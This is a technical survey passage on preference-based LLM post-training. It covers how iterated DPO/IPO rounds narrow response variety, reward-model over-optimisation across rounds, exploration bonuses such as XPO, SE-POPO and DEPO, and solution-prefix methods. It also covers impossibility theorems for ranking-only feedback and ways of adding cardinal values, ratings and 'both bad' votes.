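Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that repeated rounds can concentrate a policy on a single response even when labellers only mildly prefer it. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO that Tang and colleagues used in their offline and online tests, and reach similar conclusions for DPO.

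In the simplest case, a prompt has two responses, A and B, and labellers prefer A 60% of the time. IPO multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is the response's average chance of beating a sampled response, and then rescales. $w$ is always 0.1 higher for A than for B, so with $\beta = 0.1$, each round makes the odds of A over B $e$ (about 2.7) times as high as under the reference.

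If the reference stays at an even split, A's probability rises to 73% and stays there. If each round uses the latest policy as the new reference, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and, after five rounds, 99.3%. By then, the 40% of choices that favoured B have almost no influence on what the policy writes. Two samples from it are both A 98.7% of the time, so the next round produces hardly any comparisons worth labelling.

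A developer can also mix the two references. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest policy, the log-odds in this example settle at $1/(1-\alpha)$. That gives A 88% of the probability at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 0.9$. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for preferences that follow a consistent order and are stronger between responses further apart in that order. A weaker KL penalty, a larger share of samples from the current policy, or a reference that follows the policy more closely tends to concentrate probability on fewer responses.

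When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and all samples from the current policy, an even split between the three responses becomes unstable once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.82. The policy then keeps shifting between them, because whenever one response is the most common, the response preferred to it gains an advantage. A stronger penalty or a more fixed reference prevents this.

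To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used the ratings in HelpSteer to build tables of preferences between four responses. They had 4,924 tables with a consistent order and 118 with cycles, and simulated 3,000 rounds on each. Variety fell almost to zero at the more aggressive settings, and many of the cyclic cases oscillated. The simulations confirm the mathematics on realistic preferences, but they use exact preferences and a policy that chooses among four fixed responses, so they do not show how fast a language model would lose variety.

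Real training provides some evidence, mostly indirect. Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would narrow the range of responses they could collect, so they gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy from different rounds and stages of training. Meta had to adjust its sampling temperature as training went on, raising it to between 1.2 and 1.3 to get the best response out of 10 to 100 samples from a Llama 2 model trained with reinforcement learning. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that the performance of models learning to write code from their own attempts rose and then collapsed, which it attributes partly to less varied solutions. That training used rewards for each attempt, without rankings, so the result supports the general concern more than the specific mechanism that Chen and colleagues describe.

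### Over-optimising one reward model after another

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons should reduce over-optimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how much retraining helps over four rounds.

They replaced human labellers with a seven-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the large model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new small reward model and then a policy with PPO. They ran most versions with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was so weak that the policies had plenty of room to exploit mistakes.

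In the first round, the true quality score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from the starting model, at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted the policy each time kept a positive score even at high divergences, and the small reward model's scores were also closer to the true ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested.

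The way earlier comparisons were reused made a large difference. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Sampling from every round while holding the total constant did only slightly better than using the newest batch alone, so much of the benefit probably came from having more data, and less from mixing old and new responses. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least with the smallest models.

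Results also depended on which model each round started from. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the supervised fine-tuned model at the beginning of each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its responses had so little variety that further training had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting model and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average but could not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

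Bai and colleagues made similar choices in 2022, pooling old and new comparisons and training a new model in every round. The agreement is encouraging because their models were far larger and their labels came from people, but it does not show that four rounds or a complete reset would be best at that scale.

Resetting the policy to the starting model discards the higher success probability that earlier rounds achieved, but keeps the comparisons and the reward model trained on them. That reward model may now score good responses highly, but the policy has to learn to produce them again, and they may again be rare among its samples.

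## Obtaining candidates the current model rarely produces

When a policy rarely produces good responses, a developer can draw more samples. Training can also push the policy towards unfamiliar responses, start it partway through a correct solution, or use differences among its failed responses. A person or a stronger model can also write some of the candidates.

### Pushing the policy towards unfamiliar responses

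Online DPO usually samples both responses in a pair from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because a new kind of response appears only by chance. They prove that this approach can fail even when a prompt has only two possible responses. If the starting model almost never gives the better one, online DPO can stay well short of the best policy for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one comparison each. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

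Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to DPO's loss, a term that moves the policy towards responses whose quality is still uncertain. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one, written $\tilde y$, from the starting model. After each comparison, the new policy is the one that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right)$$

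where $y_i^+$ is the preferred response and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. The second sum is DPO's usual loss. The first sum is smaller when the policy gives less probability to what the starting model writes, and $\alpha$ sets how much this matters.

DPO's loss need not rise when a policy moves probability to a response that labellers have never compared. This is a danger when the comparisons are fixed, but XPO uses it deliberately. XPO adds a term that favours a policy that produces such a response, which a labeller then compares with another. If the response is nonsense, it loses the comparison and DPO's loss lowers its probability. If it is better than the others, the policy has produced it much sooner than it would have by chance.

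XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, the coverage coefficient of the best possible sampling distribution across all the policies the model could learn. With two possible responses, sampling each half the time gives a coefficient of at most 2, however rarely the starting model gives the better one. For text, the coefficient could be enormous unless the policies have a lot in common. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that training finds the exact minimum at every step. The researchers expect finding that minimum to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

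### When a response beats its opponent almost every time

XPO's guarantee has another weakness, which is that the number of comparisons grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the range of the true scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this to the choice of opponent. Training observes only how often one response beats another, and has to work back from that to a score gap. For small errors,

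$$\text{error in the score gap} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{error in the win probability}}{\sigma'(\text{score gap})}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. An error of 0.0001 in the win probability therefore causes an error of about 0.001 in the score gap when the gap is 2, but about 0.3 when the gap is 8.

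Suppose a policy can write two kinds of summary, and the better kind scores one point higher. The table shows how many of 10,000 comparisons each kind would lose to different opponents.

| Opponent | Losses for the weaker kind | Losses for the better kind |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the weaker kind | 5,000 | 2,689 |
| 2 points below it | 1,192 | 474 |
| 8 points below it | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Against the weakest opponent, even 10,000 labels could not reliably show which kind is better. Sampling one side of each pair from the starting model, as XPO does, creates this problem whenever the policy has improved a lot.

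Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, trains the policy against a fixed opponent, which it periodically replaces with the latest policy. Its exploration bonus favours a high estimated win rate against the current opponent rather than a high estimated score.

Replacing the opponent removes the exponential dependence because no interval has to cover the whole range of scores. Even with a very weak opponent, comparisons can easily distinguish a response that wins 73% of the time from one that wins 50%, and a 73% win rate means the response scores one point higher than the opponent. If the opponent's score rises by at least a fixed amount in each interval, it gets close to the best responses' scores after a number of intervals proportional to $R_{\max}$. The win rate then changes steeply with the score again, so a small error in the win rate causes only a small error in the score.

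Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples SE-POPO needs, which grows in proportion to $R_{\max}^7$. Doubling $R_{\max}$ from 4 to 8 multiplies this bound by 128, but it multiplies the corresponding factor in XPO's guarantee, $e^{4R_{\max}}$, by about nine million. Because both guarantees are upper bounds, they do not show how many labels either method would need in practice. The main proof for SE-POPO also assumes that win probabilities are a linear function of known features.

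The experiments compared DPO, XPO and SE-POPO over three rounds, starting from a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. A preference model replaced the labellers and also judged responses to the held-out prompts. A different judge was used for AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rates.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.2% |
| Online DPO, passive | 72.4% | 36.1% |
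| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% |

Exploration improved scores by less than one point on the held-out prompts. Both exploring methods also wrote responses about 4% longer than DPO's. The researchers attribute the extra length to the bonus, which in their implementation only lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. The full version would also need fresh samples for every update, which was too slow.

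A separate test supports the argument more directly. It compared DPO, without any exploration bonus, using two responses from the latest policy and using one from the latest policy and one from the starting model. Win rates against the starting model after three rounds were close, at 91.2% and 89.4%, but the reward model's average scores differed much more. A policy that already wins about 90% of comparisons with the starting model has little left to learn from them.

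### Tracking which differences labellers have compared

SE-POPO's bonus does not depend on which comparisons the developer already has. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add this information. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by a list of 512 numbers computed from a language model's internal activations. The difference between two such lists, $\psi$, describes how the responses in a pair differ. The method then computes an uncertainty for each pair:

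$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the scale, and the matrix $V$ accumulates the differences in all past pairs. If 99 earlier pairs differed only in length, for example, another such pair has about a tenth of the uncertainty of a pair with an equally large difference that no earlier pair has covered. Suppose labellers have compared many summaries of different lengths but never one with an invented figure against one without. A pair that differs in this second way would have a high uncertainty, and training gives such pairs a different weight in the exploration term.

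After three rounds in the same set-up, DEPO had a win rate of 74.1% on held-out prompts and 41.6% on AlpacaEval, about one point higher than the earlier method on each. Its theoretical guarantee again includes a factor exponential in the size of the reward, so DEPO lacks SE-POPO's main theoretical advantage.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on programming problems, where each comparison preferred the program that passed more test cases. These results are broken down by problem difficulty, unlike those from the chat benchmarks.

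| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Online DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO beat passive DPO by one point on hard problems and by more than four on the others. We would expect the opposite pattern if exploration mainly helped a policy find rare solutions. The gain on hard problems may be smaller because, in practice, both bonuses apply to responses the developer has already sampled. They can move probability away from familiar responses, but they contain no information about which programs are correct.

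### Why more randomness does not solve hard problems

Other exploration methods are meant to make a policy's choices more varied, regardless of what labellers have compared. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts.

One method rewarded the policy for high entropy, or spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The entropy grew out of control, and the policy solved about as few problems as with ordinary training. Allowing larger updates towards rare successes had a similar effect. Training directly for pass@k, which counts one success in several attempts as much as many, did worse than ordinary training. Pass@k can rise only if single attempts sometimes succeed, so it gives no training signal when they never do.

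The researchers also mixed 256 easier problems with 256 hard ones to test whether skills would carry over. The policy improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the policy on problems that already give rewards while progress on others stalls. In a smaller test with a single hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem made the policy take much longer to solve the hard one. These results are evidence against simply mixing difficulties, but a curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems could still work.

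### Starting part-way through a solution

A policy that must make ten correct choices in a row, each with probability 1/4, succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a reference solution supplies the first eight choices, the chance rises to 1/16. A group of eight attempts then contains a success about 40% of the time.

Qu and colleagues used this idea in their method, POPE. For each hard problem, they took a reference solution, human-written or otherwise, and tried several opening portions, called prefixes. They kept the shortest prefix from which the starting model succeeded at least once. Half of the training prompts then included the prefix. The policy trained only on its own continuations, not on the prefix text.

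After training with prefixes, the policy solved about 10 percentage points more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts when tested without a prefix, so what it learned had carried over to the full problem. The researchers suggest that it carries over because a reasoning model often goes back over earlier steps, and so practises the beginning of the solution as well as the end. When they told the model not to repeat or rephrase the prefix, it solved more problems with a prefix but fewer without one.

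Training directly on the reference solutions worked less well. If training ran long, the model memorised the solutions and its outputs became less varied, but if it stopped early, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions.

With a prefix of fixed length, the task becomes too easy as the policy improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) therefore adjusts the length throughout training so that about half of all attempts succeed. With pass-or-fail rewards, the contrast within a group is largest when the success rate $p$ is 50%. If the advantages are not divided by their standard deviation, this contrast is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 1%.

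The procedure starts by measuring how often the model succeeds with prefixes of different lengths. Every ten training steps, it compares the recent success rate with the 50% target and lengthens or shortens the prefixes accordingly. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes. Over the last fifth of training, a limit on prefix length falls to zero, so that the model practises the whole task.

Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems. All the methods in the table had the same training budget, and no test included a prefix.

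| Method | Held-out hard problems | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8% | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 63.7% | 10.1% |
| Imitating solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% | 64.7% | 11.0% |
| Fixed prefix lengths | 36.2% | 65.4% | 13.7% |
| Adjusted prefix lengths | 48.2% | 70.1% | 17.2% |

AIME is a difficult competition with few problems, so the results in that column are uncertain. On held-out problems, the gain over GRPO was 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 9 points for a four-billion-parameter one. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar results, so the exact value matters less than avoiding hopeless or trivial problems.

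Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed some problems in all 16 attempts. After training, it solved about 17% of them on the first attempt. It may already have been able to solve some of these occasionally, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. The results also come from a single researcher who has not released the training code.

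This method cannot run on rankings alone. To keep the success rate near 50%, it needs to know which attempts passed.

The prefixes in Beliaev's main experiments came from DeepSeek's R1, a much stronger model. PrefixRL, a related method, takes them from earlier successful samples instead. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that PrefixRL reached the same training reward twice as fast as first training the model to imitate those samples and then running reinforcement learning, even counting the compute spent finding them. The developer needs only one successful sample per problem, from the same model or another, but finding one for the hardest problems can still take a great deal of compute.

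### Learning from failures alone

Even without a reference solution, some failures may be closer to success than others. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs of this in failed attempts at mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps, with eight attempts at each problem per step. They then separated failures on problems the model later solved from failures on problems it kept failing.

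In failed responses to problems it later solved, the model was more uncertain near the beginning. To measure this, the researchers estimated how many next tokens the model was effectively choosing between at each point, then divided the average over the first fifth of the response by the average over the whole response. If the model chooses between four equally likely tokens throughout the first fifth and is certain afterwards, the averages are 4 and 1.6, so the ratio is 2.5.

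Their method, NAPO, uses this ratio to rank the attempts in an all-fail group, where GRPO would make no update. The attempt with the highest ratio gets an advantage of −1, the one with the lowest gets 0, and the others fall in between. The failures that look closest to success therefore get the largest penalty. The researchers argue that a penalty changes little where the model is nearly certain, but where it is still undecided, making one wrong path less likely shifts probability to nearby alternatives, one of which may be right.

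The table gives the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Math-Beyond | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.3% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 100% |
| After GRPO | 70.0% | 46.7% | 33.7% | 97.5% |
| After NAPO | 80.0% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 97.5% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so NAPO's advantage over GRPO amounts to three problems in one year and two in the other. On Math-Beyond, which is designed to test whether training extends what a model can solve, the untrained model solved the most problems. Training with NAPO reduced the number solved, but by less than training with GRPO did.

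Giving every failure the same small penalty worked worse than NAPO on all four sets, by 17.5 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.4 on Math-Beyond. The differences between failures therefore appear to provide some useful information, although the researchers did not repeat the training to measure variation between runs. With a Llama model, NAPO beat GRPO on some tests and lost on others.

Once a group contains a correct sample, giving it more weight may be more useful than adjusting the penalties. When Gan and colleagues doubled the advantage of rare correct answers, average pass@k was almost six points higher than with the best alternative. Their method needs at least one correct sample, whereas Zhu and colleagues try to get the model to produce the first one sooner.

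### Ranking outside responses beside the policy's own

If an editor adds a fifth summary, without an invented figure, to the four factory summaries, the labeller can rank it first. The five summaries then yield ten comparisons, four of which favour leaving the figure out.

Those four comparisons also favour the editor's other habits, such as shorter sentences. The editor could avoid much of this by deleting only the figure from Summary A, so that the two versions differ in little else.

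Developers more often take outside responses from other models. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, collected four responses from the model in training and four from other models for each prompt. It then compared ways of choosing four training pairs per prompt, keeping the distribution of quality gaps the same. Pairing each of the four outside responses with one of the model's own worked best, beating pairs of only outside responses by 1.38 points and pairs of only the model's own by 2.56.

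Pairing an outside response with one of the policy's own samples introduces a response the policy might not have produced and compares it directly with the policy's current behavior. Two of the policy's own samples may share the same fault, and the differences between two outside responses may be unrelated to the policy's faults.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from an existing dataset. The developer samples eight responses from the model, uses a reward model to pick the best, and pairs it with the response that the dataset marks as preferred. Either response can be ranked higher in this new pair, so the model learns from the dataset's response when it is better, without being pulled back towards it when it is weaker.

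The model's own samples seem to be more useful for some tasks than others. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that they help mostly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The paper treats them as complementary to responses from other sources.

Outside responses can also be too good for comparisons to be informative. If a much stronger model's summary scores 8 points above everything the policy writes, it wins almost every comparison. The labels then show that the gap is large, but they provide little information about which of the policy's own attempts are better. That information still has to come from comparisons among the policy's samples or with responses from a moderately better model.

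### When nobody can write part of the answer

Prefixes and outside candidates both require someone to have already produced at least part of a good response. For a school mathematics problem or a news summary, the only obstacle is the expense. For an unsolved mathematical problem, nobody has a solution to cut a prefix from, and an expert's partial attempt may not lead to one.

Exploration bonuses and graded penalties for failures can be used without a reference solution, but they need a judge that can recognise progress. Xie and colleagues point out that checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one, so repeated proposals and feedback could in principle take a model beyond what people can do. The evidence so far is weaker than that argument. DEPO improved on passive sampling by one point on hard programming problems, and after NAPO training, the model solved fewer Math-Beyond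 problems within 256 attempts than before.

Successful samples from a large search can replace a human solution if a program or proof checker can confirm them. A developer could use a great deal of computation to find one success, then use its opening as a prefix for later samples so that successes become common. Where no reliable check exists, as with a long-term policy proposal, a labeller can still rank the attempts, but the developer cannot tell which of them, if any, succeeded.

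## Adding judgements of whether a response is good enough

Two impossibility theorems give reasons to doubt that enough comparisons can make up for not knowing whether any attempt succeeded. Both concern trade-offs between prompts, which depend on how large each improvement is. A developer who knows the size of every improvement still needs a pass mark, and there are several ways to collect one.

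### One strategy for three prompts

Rafailov and colleagues could ignore the level of the scores because a policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. That works if training can adjust the answer to each prompt separately. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves some answers can make others worse.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) builds this restriction into a simple model of training. A pretrained model has a fixed list of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step. It sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories and assigns each category a strategy or a random mix of strategies. Training can change the sorting and the assignments but cannot add a strategy. Prompts far outnumber categories, so prompts that need different strategies often share a category.

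The developer in this model can compare any two strategies on any prompt and find out, without error and at any point in training, which gives the better response.

In the smallest example there are three prompts, three strategies and one category, so the same strategy has to answer everything. These illustrative values fit the example:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
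| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

C is the best choice overall, although it never ranks first. In this setting, standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, an election method that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A gets four points, C three and B two, so RLHF selects A.

No other algorithm can solve this from the rankings alone. Suppose C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt. Every ranking would stay the same, but A would be far better than C, with a total of 2 against 0.3. An algorithm that uses only rankings must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

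The trouble here comes from the sizes of the gaps between values, which the developer cannot learn even from perfectly consistent choices. The prompt offset does not cause it, because adding a constant to all three values for one prompt raises every total equally.

### How large the loss can be

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from rankings. If the model has $m$ strategies, some set of values always makes the trained model worse than the best attainable one by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{m}$.

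The proof is easiest to follow with an example that has 100 strategies and ten groups of prompts. Every internal category contains a roughly equal mix of the ten groups. Strategy 1 ranks first for prompts in the first group, strategy 2 ranks first for prompts in the second, and so on. The remaining strategies rank in the same order for all prompts.

The algorithm receives these rankings and chooses a mix of strategies for a category. The ten favourites share the probability, so at least one of them gets 10% or less. The proof sets the values only after this choice. For one group whose favourite got 10% or less, that favourite is worth almost 1 and the other strategies almost nothing. For the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

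The trained model then earns at most about $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$ per prompt. Always using the neglected strategy would earn $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, nearly six times as much.

### What labellers' disagreements add

Real labellers do not always make the same choice, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap between two responses from how often labellers choose each one. Earlier proofs that RLHF can find the best policy rely on this relationship.

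Zhao and colleagues object that developers mostly cannot verify the relationship, and that a slightly different one brings the problem back. Suppose the probability of choosing response $a$ over response $b$ is

$$\frac{u_a}{u_a + u_b}$$

where $u$ is the value of a response. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give a probability of 75%, but so do values of 0.09 and 0.03. The first improvement is worth ten times as much as the second, and labellers' choices look identical.

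This is the usual Bradley–Terry formula with $r = \ln u$. Adding a prompt offset to $r$ multiplies the value of every response to that prompt by the same number. The offset therefore affects trade-offs between prompts if the developer cares about $u$ and the labels reveal only $r$. In this version, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $m$ itself. The bound is larger partly because the proof allows some prompts to be worth more in total than others, which the first theorem rules out.

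### A few scores among many rankings

Adding even a few scores to the rankings can greatly reduce the loss. A score can be a flag on an especially poor response or a statement of how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that, with $m$ strategies, a number of scores proportional to $(\log m)^2$ keeps the loss below a constant factor that doesn't depend on $m$. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 multiplies this number of scores by four, whereas the worst-case loss without scores grows by a factor of about ten.

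That result applies to ordinary elections, in which one candidate serves all the voters. Training can also change which prompts share a strategy, which is more like redrawing electoral districts. The paper does not extend the guarantee to that case.

A remedy that takes less work is to have labellers mark a tie unless one response is much better. In the three-prompt example, C would then tie with the winner on every prompt, while A and B would each lose at least once. This works only when coarse judgements capture everything that matters.

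### Does the model fit real training?

The theorem describes a worst case. In its proof, the values are chosen in response to what the algorithm did, and nothing suggests that users' needs follow such an unfavourable pattern. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of strategies, and researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add new ones.

Zhao and colleagues offer one realistic case. Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they stop and recheck earlier steps. The researchers analysed responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found that most backtracking served no purpose. The model cannot easily detect when it needs to backtrack, so frequent backtracking may be the best general policy, like strategy C.

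To test how a labeller would judge backtracking, the researchers selected two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a labeller, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, so training on such comparisons would teach a model not to backtrack.

But backtracking is most useful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the test excluded such pairs by design. In those pairs, a labeller who noticed the error would prefer the backtracking answer. The experiment shows that labels can penalise a useful habit on problems where it was unnecessary, but not that a full set of comparisons would penalise it overall. The researchers did not train a policy to test this.

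### The second impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with a much shorter proof. Suppose two developers are each choosing between two models. The first model gives a better answer to a medical question, and the second gives a better answer to a question about style. The developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and the other cares more about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that learns only from these comparisons must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

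The proof works only if training cannot produce a third model with the better answer to both questions. If it could, both developers would want that model and could identify it from the rankings. As evidence that real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it began.

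### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their remedy borrows a method from economics. A labeller chooses the better of two responses and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If $w$ is that amount, the reward model learns to minimise

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $y'$ is the preferred response. The same loss works for DPO, with the policy's implied scores in place of $r$. Whitfill and Slocum call this version cardinal DPO (CDPO).

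They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, using conversations from Chatbot Arena and from an Anthropic dataset. No money changed hands. Labellers reported that stating an amount made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer. The values distinguish between pairs that an ordinary comparison would each record as one win. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

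On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting the stated amounts was 56% lower than DPO's. This test favours CDPO, which is trained on the same kind of error, whereas DPO doesn't use the amounts. Even a model that predicted no difference for every pair might score better on it than one that confidently predicted differences of the wrong size.

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment comparing two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO agreed with the labellers 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

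Whitfill and Slocum also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the labellers' judgements with each method:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

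CDPO did better on the pairs people cared about and worse on style, as expected from a method that focuses on large improvements. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, rose by about half but stayed low.

These results only weakly support the method in practice. Both models ranked pairs barely better than chance, and their accuracy varied greatly with the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.25$, both were right only 34% of the time, well below chance. When a reward model supplied exact gap sizes in place of human amounts, CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, so the method's performance may depend heavily on how accurately people can state what an improvement is worth.

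### A scale without a pass mark

A labeller who states how much they would pay for a better response is still comparing two responses. Suppose they would pay $5 to replace the factory summary containing 3,000 invented job losses with the one containing 400. That improvement can then be compared with improvements to other summaries, but the labeller might consider both factory summaries unusable.

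Whitfill and Slocum prove this limit themselves. Two sets of scores express the same preferences over models whenever

$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x)$$

for some positive number $a$ and any function $b$ of the prompt. The term $b(x)$ is the prompt offset. It does no harm when the task is to choose a model, because every model has to answer the same prompts and so gets the same total from $b$. It matters when the developer has to decide whether to publish a summary, or whether to imitate it in later training. That decision needs a judgement of the summary itself.

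### Ratings beside rankings

Ratings are the obvious source of a pass mark. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset with both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Labellers rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better response in each pair and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs.

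The comparisons added detail that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A reward model trained on ratings gives scores with a defined meaning, such as 4 for perfectly helpful and 3 for mostly helpful on the helpfulness scale, so it can filter data by a fixed threshold. According to Wang and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry model can only filter responses relative to others for the same prompt.

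Their best reward model was trained first on ratings and then on comparisons. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a test of whether a model ranks pairs correctly, compared with 93.0 for ratings alone and 92.7 for comparisons alone. A further step that exaggerated the effect of the comparisons raised this to 94.1. The scores the model gave to responses in the benchmark then ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, although it had started out predicting ratings between 0 and 4. Training on comparisons had improved the rankings without preserving the scale. RewardBench does not measure this change, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

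A developer who wants both a ranking and a rating would do better to keep them as separate outputs. If the top-ranked summary of the factory article gets a predicted rating of 1, the developer can leave it out of the supervised fine-tuning data. The developer can still use the comparisons within the group for preference training, since they correctly show that some failures are worse than others.

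The ratings themselves must be informative about differences between prompts, as they were in the *Poolwise* experiments.

### Votes that both responses are bad

A developer can also add a "neither response is valid" option to an ordinary comparison. Labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference could choose it when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Wang and colleagues then excluded those pairs from the data. This protects a Bradley–Terry model from arbitrary labels, but it discards the direct evidence about which pairs failed.

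Chatbot Arena, where members of the public write a prompt and compare two anonymous models' answers, has the largest collection of such votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters marked both answers as bad in 17.0% of these votes and called a tie in another 18.7%.

Rankings of models usually treat a vote that both answers are good the same as a vote that both are bad. *RSI Arena* (2026), for example, fits its ratings by counting either vote as half a win for each side, so two excellent answers have the same effect on the ratings as two useless ones.

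*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a way to keep the difference. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a fixed score of zero, and the chance of a "both bad" vote rises when both real models score low. A simplified version shows why this fixes the level. Suppose the voter picks the best of three options, A, B and the imaginary bad answer, with probabilities in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. The chance of a "both bad" vote is then

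$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The extra button gets 3.5% of votes when the scores are 3 and 2, and 99.9% when they are −7 and −8. Among voters who pick a winner, 73.1% choose A in both cases, so only the extra button's share of the vote distinguishes them.

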